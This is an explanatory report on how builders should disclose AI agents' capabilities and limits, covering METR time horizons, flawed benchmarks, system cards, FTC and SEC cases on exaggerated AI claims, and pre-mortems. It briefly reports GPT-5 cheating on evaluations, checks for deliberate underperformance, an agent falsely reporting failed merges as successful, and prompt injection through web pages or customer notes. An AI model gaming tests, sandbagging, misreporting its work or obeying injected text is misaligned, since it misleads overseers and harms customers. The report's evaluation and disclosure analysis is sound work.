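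An agent's time horizon can depend heavily on the success rate used to measure it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. A company that called it a "12-hour agent" would have been right by METR's definition, but a customer who needed it to succeed four times out of five should have given it tasks of about an hour. Extending the same curve to 95% success gives a horizon of roughly five minutes. That estimate is unreliable, because METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon and cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

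A time horizon also doesn't reflect what happens when an agent fails. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an agent that stops and asks for help gets the same score as one that wipes a database.

### How far the figure carries

A computer can mark most of METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. It warned that the acceleration may not extend to other work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. Models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above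 the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon at 33 times what OpenAI measured on its internal tasks, and 41 times what Google measured. Part of the gap arises because Naam converted scores on another index into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. METR also times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than a company's experienced staff would. These differences alone probably can't explain a factor of 33, so builders should not promise that an agent will handle a customer's eight-hour jobs just because it handles METR's eight-hour tasks.

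The horizons themselves are also uncertain. When METR expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long people take. But a consistent error in those times as large as the variation between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

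Describing an agent's improvement as a multiple can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though a builder could truthfully advertise both as tenfold improvements.

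### Faulty tests

A builder can report a score honestly and still mislead people if the test is bad. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Agents scored significantly higher on the corrected set. They also seemed less overconfident, because the faulty version had marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong.

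Other tests make agents look more capable than they are. SWE-bench, a popular programming test, accepts a change to a program if the program then passes automatic checks. The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the programs rejected half of the changes that had passed, for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those maintainers would dispute a builder's claim that a SWE-bench score is the share of problems "solved".

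Agents can also pass a test by cheating. METR, which reviews and rescores suspicious runs, caught GPT-5 cheating many times during its 2025 evaluation. A builder who reports an automatic score without reading a sample of the agent's actions can't know how much of the score came from cheating.

A model may also have seen the answers to published tasks during training. When METR removed the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate because the model is especially good at that type of task. Builders should still give a range with the headline figure, because removing a small share of the tasks can change it by 40%.

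Even a sound test covers only what its designers chose to record. Pallikala and Hariprasad point out that WebArena, which tests agents on tasks such as booking travel and managing email, does not record whether an agent exceeded its authority. They propose scoring agents on evidence from their actions and messages, with raters noting when there is too little evidence to judge. They have not yet tried this on real agents.

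### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organisation can test whether an agent can do its work by giving the agent some of that work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this. Epoch collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the same standard as human colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmarks can differ from real work. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Some developers also train their models for the test.

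In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November results met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for builders not to let an agent grade itself.

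Epoch's result shows that two models can score almost the same on an index but differ widely on the work a particular buyer needs. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better in general, because Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, whose own staff graded them. A different test published the same month, with 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called the model bad at software engineering.

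Sellers can exploit differences between benchmarks. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Each company could truthfully have claimed to have the better model. But if either had sold its model as a coding agent, honesty would have required it to cite the software engineering score, even if that score favoured its competitor.

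### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what developers publish about their agents. The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that were available to the public at the end of 2025. Each had to work with little supervision, plan towards broad goals, act on the world through tools, and adapt to new kinds of task. Each also had to be important, for instance by attracting at least 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 platforms for automating office work.

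Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its developer, abilities, autonomy, stop controls and safety tests. They used only public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, and only 4 of the 30 had offered substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. By contrast, nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any accompanying report of safety tests.

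These figures measure disclosure, and a company may have run careful tests without publishing them. Private testing would be good for safety, but it doesn't satisfy the duty of honesty, because customers can't tell whether it happened. The list also favours large companies and excludes agents built for a single profession. Smaller builders may disclose more or less than the companies listed.

Some companies say their agents have been tested but don't publish enough detail for the claim to count as evidence. HubSpot said that an outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, its product that lets businesses build their own agents, but didn't publish the method or results. Perplexity had published no safety evaluation of its Comet browser agent, which had the highest level of autonomy in the index, although security researchers had shown that a malicious web page could give it commands.

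### What belongs in a system card

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model or agent to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others had at most a card for the underlying model. A card for the model isn't enough, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once someone connects it to a bank account.

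OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent reports tests of forbidden uses, attempts to get around its rules, invented facts, fairness, hacking, autonomy, and help with biological and other weapons. These matter to the public, but a customer who wants to know whether the agent will book the right flight twice in a row needs other information as well. A good card for an agent would contain at least:

- the version of the model, tools, instructions and permissions that the builder tested
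- how the builder chose the tasks, and whether anyone checked the answer keys
- the number of attempts per task, and how many tasks the agent always, sometimes and never completed
- results with reworded instructions and failing tools
- the worst things the agent did, how often it did them, and whether anyone could undo them
- who ran the tests, who paid them, and who could edit their report
- what the builder did not test, and what it is keeping back

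Readers need to know the terms of outside tests, because the developer usually controls access to the model. METR (2026) sets a good example in its summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR discloses that Anthropic did not pay for the work, and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft before METR approved the final text. Readers may still wonder what Anthropic changed.

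### Understatement and exaggerated danger

Builders can also mislead people by making an agent seem weaker than it is. A company might do this to avoid safeguards that the law or its own policy requires for stronger models. The people who deploy the agent may then give it access they would have refused if they had known what it could do.

Understatement can also be accidental. The faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look less accurate than they were. A poor software set-up can do the same, which is why METR first tries each model on a small group of tasks and adjusts the tools around it. A model might also underperform deliberately. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this and concluded that it was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about whether the results could be misleading,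 so outsiders still depended partly on the developer's honesty.

Exaggerating an agent's danger is also dishonest, even if it looks like caution. A warning that an agent is almost too powerful to release can impress investors and may persuade legislators to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It can also lead officials to prepare for the wrong risk and the public to ignore later warnings.

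Suppose a company announces that its agent "can break into secure servers", but the agent did so only once in 200 attempts, after engineers had turned off its safeguards. The announcement is true as a claim about capability, but it misleads people who take it to describe what the agent normally does. A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can make many attempts and ignore the failures. Pass@k is therefore the right kind of figure here, although it made the refund agent look more reliable than it was. At one success in 200, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An honest warning includes the success rate, the conditions and the number of attempts an attacker could make.

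METR's summary of Mythos 5.2 avoids both faults. METR describes the model as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also says the model probably can't fully automate AI research and development, and is explicit that this judgment is uncertain.

### Reasons to withhold information

Security is sometimes a good reason to withhold details. If a builder knows the exact words that make its agent leak files, publishing them before there is a fix would help attackers. This justifies withholding the instructions for the attack, but very little else. The builder can still say that the weakness exists, which permissions make it dangerous, and what users should switch off until it is fixed. An attacker also usually learns little from a published failure rate that a few hours of trying wouldn't reveal.

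Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, and it isn't only commercial if faster progress everywhere would leave less time for safety work. But the removals leave readers unable to check the conclusions for themselves. Readers should probably insist on at least as much disclosure as METR provided. It had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important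 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The argument from trade secrets is strongest for methods, such as how a company trains its models, and weak for results that affect the customer. A rival learns little from knowing that an agent merges the wrong records in 1% of attempts, but a shop that uses the agent may lose a customer's order history.

Builders also say, correctly, that they can't disclose abilities that come to light only after release. Users connect agents to new tools and find uses that no tester tried. This excuses a builder for not knowing about an ability, but not for writing "the agent cannot delete files" because it deleted none in 100 tests. An agent that deletes a file in 3% of attempts has almost a 5% chance of deleting nothing in 100 independent tests. The builder should report the 100 tests and leave out "cannot", unless something outside the model, such as a missing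 permission, makes deletion impossible. Once users find a new ability, the builder no longer has this excuse, and keeping quiet about the ability is concealment.

### A specimen

An honest statement for the customer-list agent that merged a father's and son's records might read like this, with invented figures:

> These results are for version 4.1 in October 2026. The agent is permitted to edit and merge customer records but not to export them. The firm's own staff gave it 200 clean-up jobs on copies of three shops' customer lists and ran each job five times. No outside group has tested it. The agent got 91% of the 1,000 attempts right. It completed 156 jobs correctly every time, 36 some of the time, and 8 never. When staff reworded the requests, its overall success fell to 86%. In 11 attempts, it merged the records of two different people, usually relatives at the same address, and in 6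 of those it reported that the job had gone well. Users can undo a merge for 30 days and should check all merges between people who share an address. Staff did not test lists of more than 20,000 records or names in non-Latin scripts. Text hidden in a customer's notes can make the agent change other records. The firm is withholding the exact wording until it has a fix, and until then the agent should not read notes that customers have written. The firm will repeat these tests for each new version and add any serious failure that users report.

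## What happens to companies that overstate what their AI can do?

The seller of that customer-list agent would probably have broken US consumer law if it had advertised the agent as "99% accurate" without testing it, even if everyone at the firm believed the figure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but prosecutors who bring a fraud charge do. This is one reason some companies that exaggerate have to reword a web page while others face a criminal indictment.

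### The test for deception

Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and likely to affect their decisions. Sellers also need a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they make it. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a decision by the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, lists the factors that determine how much evidence a seller needs. They include how easily the seller could have gathered the evidence, what happens to customers if the claim is false, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. These factors suggest a fairly high standard for agents, because a builder can usually test its agent hundreds of times on copies of real work, and a customer who believes a false claim may lose records.

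The FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, lacked reliable evidence for its advertised accuracy of 98%. According to the FTC, Workado had prepared the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and independent testers had measured 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. That is about as accurate as guessing would be if half the texts were human. According to the Federal Register (2025), the complaint called the claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it, any one of which would have been enough to support the charge. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

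The Copilot decision shows that an omission can be excused if it isn't material to customers. Microsoft had said that Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, could summarise "large amounts of data". The National Advertising Division thought customers would take this to mean that there were no important limits on their files. Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words but rewrite only those of up to 3,000. The Division let the claim stand because Microsoft's records showed that very few users exceeded the limits or complained about them. Such records could understate the problem, though, because people who know about a limit stop exceeding it.

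### A sales agent that could not make calls

The FTC's clearest case so far about an AI agent is against Air AI, a Phoenix company that sold software that was supposed to replace telephone salespeople. The company advertised that the software could hold conversations of up to 40 minutes, had "perfect recall", and could act on its own across more than 5,000 applications. Customers paid between $15,000 and $100,000 for packages that also included business coaching or a licence to resell the software.

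According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), some customers never got the talking agent, and others found that it often couldn't place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address. One licence holder spent months preparing an agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers when the script had none. The licence holder decided not to show it to the building company.

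The FTC put customers' losses at roughly $19 million. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, but agreed to suspend most of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay. They would pay $50,000, about 26 cents for every $100 customers lost. The proposed order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product.

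The FTC also alleged that Air AI had invented earnings figures and rarely honoured its refund guarantee, which brought the company under special rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. It is harder for the FTC to get money back when a company hasn't broken such rules. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue again in federal court. A company that only exaggerates what its agent can do therefore faces less financial risk than one that also makes false claims about what customers will earn.

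A settlement can avoid that delay. Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms had no such technology and were reselling email lists at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. DLA Piper counts this as the FTC's thirteenth case about exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and says seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. Firms that sell agents to companies therefore can't assume that consumer law protects only households.

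### When exaggeration becomes fraud

Start-ups also have a strong motive to mislead investors, because an AI label can raise a company's valuation. The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI did this "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases.

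Prosecutors allege that the share of purchases the AI completed was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed orders by hand. The allegations about what Saniger knew and hid matter most for fraud, because hiding the true automation rate is much harder to explain as a mistake than reporting a wrong one. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that showed it, and justified the secrecy by calling the data a "trade secret".

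Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has also sued Saniger, who has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (June 2026) described this as the first case over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement, with a court conference set for 5 November. A trial would be useful whatever the verdict, because companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the accusations, and the courts have therefore had little chance to decide how far these legal theories extend.

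AI companies can face charges of misleading investors on grounds that would apply to any company. In August 2026 the start-up GenesisAI and its founder settled charges that they had misled more than 4,000 investors by misrepresenting revenue, valuation and customer demand (SEC, 2026).

### A name can be a claim

Customers learn a product's name even if they never read its manual. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words, and still couldn't in December 2025. The department ruled that both names were misleading.

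A judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already renamed the other feature at issue "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, so it avoided suspension.

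The ruling came more than four years after the advertisements began, and Tesla gave up the Autopilot name but did not have to suspend sales. The change may even have suited the company. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards the supervised system at $99 a month.

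Builders of agents choose names like "autonomous bookkeeper." A user who buys one may stop checking the books, just as a driver who trusts the word "self-driving" may stop watching the road. A company that adds "supervised" to the name at least tells users that they still need to check the work.

### Agent washing

Some companies sell products as AI agents that aren't agents. This is called agent washing, after "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. The best-known estimate of how common it is comes from Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to companies buying technology. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of AI agent vendors were genuine, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

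The figure is rough because it depends on where Gartner drew the line between an agent and an assistant. Software can be more or less of an agent, so another analyst could draw the line elsewhere and get a very different number. The figure is also well over a year old, and models have improved a lot since then. But in May 2026 Gartner (2026) warned that sellers of supply chain planning software were still relabelling conventional automation as agents. Real autonomy in that field would mean generating plans, choosing the best one and carrying it out without human intervention, and Gartner said most products couldn't do this.

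Agent washing doesn't always leave the buyer with bad software. Gartner itself recommends traditional automation for simple, repetitive tasks. A firm might sell an "AI agent" for invoices that only follows fixed rules, and a buyer whose invoices all look alike may be happy with it. Another buyer, told that the agent would handle unusual invoices, might dismiss the clerk who used to deal with them. That buyer has a much stronger legal complaint, because the seller also made a promise about what the software could do. None of the cases against Air AI, Workado, Nate, Microsoft or Tesla depended on the word "agent" alone.

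### Boasts, demonstrations and selected figures

American law generally tolerates puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on them. Air AI's phrase "the world's most sophisticated conversational AI" might have been harmless by itself. But sellers can't count on a word being too vague to matter. Microsoft said that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data". The National Advertising Division looked up "seamlessly" in a dictionary and treated it as a factual claim that users could move between applications without interruption. Copilot's Business Chat could only write text, which users then had to paste into Word or PowerPoint. The Division recommended that Microsoft disclose this. It also held that advertisers must be able to support every message a reasonable customer might take from their words, including unintended ones.

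Staged demonstrations have long been risky. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Colgate-Palmolive over a television commercial in which its shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The Court considered the hidden substitution deceptive even if the cream could eventually soften real sandpaper. More recently, the truck maker Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered other claims. In a subtler case, the SEC alleges that staff at Nate gave investors' own orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly.

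Companies can also mislead people with a genuine recording. An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a company could film ten attempts and publish one that worked. These cases leave open whether that is illegal. Under the FTC's test, it probably would be if viewers reasonably took the film to show what usually happens. A caption giving the number of attempts would largely solve the problem.

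Companies can also mislead by reporting only selected test scores. The Workado case shows that a company can't advertise a figure for all kinds of text when its evidence covers only one. The National Advertising Division also requires evidence to fit the claim, and says that a literally true statement can still mislead. It applied this strictly to Microsoft's claim that 75% of users who had used Copilot for more than ten weeks "say they are more productive". A survey of 885 users supported the number, but the Division decided that, despite the word "say", readers would take it as evidence of actual productivity, which the survey hadn't measured. Microsoft disagreed about the wording but promised to follow the Division's recommendations.

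The Division's strictness seems justified, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The law may not penalize a company that names a test and reports its score correctly but leaves out another test on which a rival did better. That omission would often fall short of the honesty that professional codes require, but a regulator would have to show that it was likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something they cared about.

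### Who pays

Regulators usually pursue the company rather than its founders. They did so with Workado, Tesla and the three "Active Listening" companies. Microsoft's case was also against the company, although it was before the National Advertising Division, which can't fine anyone. Founders are at more risk when the company is small or investors have lost money. The FTC named all three of Air AI's owners in its case. Kubient, an advertising company, claimed without any supporting data that its AI caught about 300% more fraud than competing products. Its former chief executive was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, in a criminal case about the company's accounts. Nikola's founder received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

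Employees below the top executives can be sued too. *FTC Updates (January 19–January 30, 2026)* (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, 2026) reports that the FTC also sued the operations manager of Growth Cave, a seller of business opportunities. The case included allegations about the company's "AI software" (DLA Piper, 2026).

None of these cases penalised anyone for working as an engineer. That seems fair in Nate's case, at least on the prosecutors' account. They say Saniger hid the automation rate from most employees and ordered the engineering team to build the kind of simple bots Nate had told investors it didn't use. An engineer who built one wouldn't necessarily have known what investors had heard. But the FTC's complaint against Air AI describes the owners as people who controlled "or participated in" advertising and selling. An engineer who made up an accuracy figure for an advertisement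 could also fit that description.

Suppliers can also be liable for what their customers say. The FTC accused the two smaller "Active Listening" firms of giving Cox Media Group misleading sales material that Cox used on its own customers. A model developer that gave a deployer false test results for a brochure could face the same charge. The FTC has become more reluctant to extend suppliers' liability beyond such cases. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, opposed that order from the start. He argued that the agency shouldn't penalise a developer merely because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive.

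## What is a pre-mortem, and does it work?

A company can disclose only the failures it knows about, so the duty to disclose an agent's limits depends on the duty to look for them. One of the easiest ways to start looking is a pre-mortem, in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and writes down why. A team can hold one before it has anything to test. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, and people have often misquoted the main statistic in its favour. There is fairly good evidence that pre-mortems lower people's confidence in a plan and help them identify more possible problems, but the evidence that they prevent failures is much weaker.

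### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a two-page article in Harvard Business Review, describes the procedure. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina, tried it soon afterwards and later wrote more detailed instructions. These appear in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by EFCOG, a group of companies that run US Department of Energy sites.

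| Step | Klein's article | Savannah River version |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The team hears the plan | The same, but the plan includes the first period of operation, and an experienced outsider may join |
| Announced failure | The leader says that the project has failed spectacularly | The facilitator adds details, such as lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other in the street |
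| Silent writing | Each person spends a few minutes listing every reason for the failure | The same, for up to 20 minutes, with no talking |
| Reading round | Each person reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out | The same, with the reasons on large sheets around the walls |
| Ranking | None | Optional: each person puts, say, three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most |
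| Revision | The project manager goes through the list afterwards and strengthens the plan | The whole team writes a response under each risk before leaving |

People write silently first because the most talkative people tend to dominate ordinary brainstorming, and the others follow them. People then take turns reading out one reason at a time, so that the first speaker doesn't give everyone else's reasons before they can speak.

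Revising the plan is the weakest step in Klein's version, because the project manager does it alone and is often the person most invested in the original. At Savannah River, the people who raised a problem can at least see whether the proposed response deals with it.

### Two reasons it might work

Klein's first explanation is "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Someone asked what might go wrong with a plan can reasonably answer "not much", but if they are told that it did go wrong, they have to come up with causes.

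The second explanation is social. McKinsey Quarterly notes that a team is usually at its most harmonious when a project begins, so raising problems can seem disloyal. Members may hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism. In a pre-mortem, finding fault is the task, so the person who says nothing looks uncooperative. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that a newcomer belonged there.

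Klein's own examples mostly illustrate the social explanation. One team was preparing software for military planners. During the pre-mortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kick-off meeting said that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Finding this problem took little imagination, because people in the room already knew about both the fault and the solution. In another session, an executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kick-off meeting. Klein invented the method and chose these successes himself, so they show how a pre-mortem can help but not how often it does.

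If the social explanation is the main one, a pre-mortem will work less well where people are afraid of their manager. Participants read their reasons aloud, so everyone knows who said what, and a worried engineer can list only harmless ones.

The two explanations also make different predictions. Assuming failure should help even a person working alone, whereas permission to criticise should matter only in a group whose members have something to lose. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared individual and group pre-mortems among 43 students in *Premortem* and found no significant difference in how much confidence fell. But the plan was an email telling students to change their passwords after a security breach, and criticising it would not put anyone's career at risk, so the experiment hardly tested the social explanation, which remains plausible. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate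 difference.

### The 30% claim

Klein cited only one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The word "correctly" appears to be a mistake. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. At that rate, someone who would have listed ten causes would list thirteen, and the extra three might include the one that later ruins the project or might all be far-fetched.

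Some later accounts overstate the claim. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026), a paper about helping clinic patients to stop smoking, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, but the researchers measured only how many explanations people gave. A team that believes this version may greatly overestimate how many of its real dangers it has found.

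### Lower confidence

The clearest effect of a pre-mortem is to make people less confident in their plan. In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's 2010 study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

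Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop in another experiment with the password email. They asked 53 students to imagine that the plan had failed, imagine that it had succeeded, or do an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed significantly from those who did the unrelated task.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports larger studies that point the same way. In a pilot and three preregistered studies, a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and gave reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or weren't asked to imagine anything. Participants were less confident after a pre-mortem, especially compared with those who imagined success.

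People tend to be overconfident about their plans, so lower confidence is probably an improvement on average, but it isn't the same as better judgement. The students never carried out the lockdown plan, so nobody knows whether they had been too confident in it. An exercise that made people equally gloomy about good and bad plans would have produced the same result.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI agent built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. When researchers used an adversarial prompt on the agent, its confidence fell by the same amount whether it had succeeded or failed. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of each of ten jobs and gets six right. Lowering every estimate to 60% makes them accurate on average, but the user still can't tell which four jobs to check.

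The recovery in confidence is also a reason for caution, because a team may finish the pre-mortem reassured by solutions it has written down but not yet built.

### More reasons, and perhaps better ones

The best evidence that pre-mortems improve the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

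A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot "black swans", the unexpected and potentially disastrous problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the panel could compare the lists with what had gone wrong. The main weakness is that the experiment was small, since 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams.

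Ordinary brainstorming may be easy to beat. Results are mixed when pre-mortems are compared with a more demanding alternative, asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 members of university organisations reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but no significant difference in the number of either. In another experiment, 82 people examined a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons. A pre-mortem may help most when people don't already know a plan well.

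Pre-mortems can also lead people to overlook their own part in a failure. In Gandhi and colleagues' studies, people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. These were individuals predicting their own results, so a team reviewing shared work may behave differently. But a team building an agent could easily list careless users and faulty websites and leave out its own decision to give the agent too many permissions. The leader could guard against this by asking for at least one cause of failure that the team could have prevented.

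EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems from Savannah River, where the method had been used for years. In sessions of about three hours, participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per pre-mortem. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers, of which 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews.

EFCOG concluded that the pre-mortem finds risks "far more efficiently" than other methods, but the records can't establish that, because the pre-mortem came first and whichever method comes first will find the obvious risks. The pre-mortems also missed 112 risks that later reviews found. EFCOG says that roughly a fifth of these were serious, about the same proportion as among the risks the pre-mortems found. If so, the pre-mortems missed about 20 serious risks, so a team shouldn't treat one as a complete search.

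### Fewer failures

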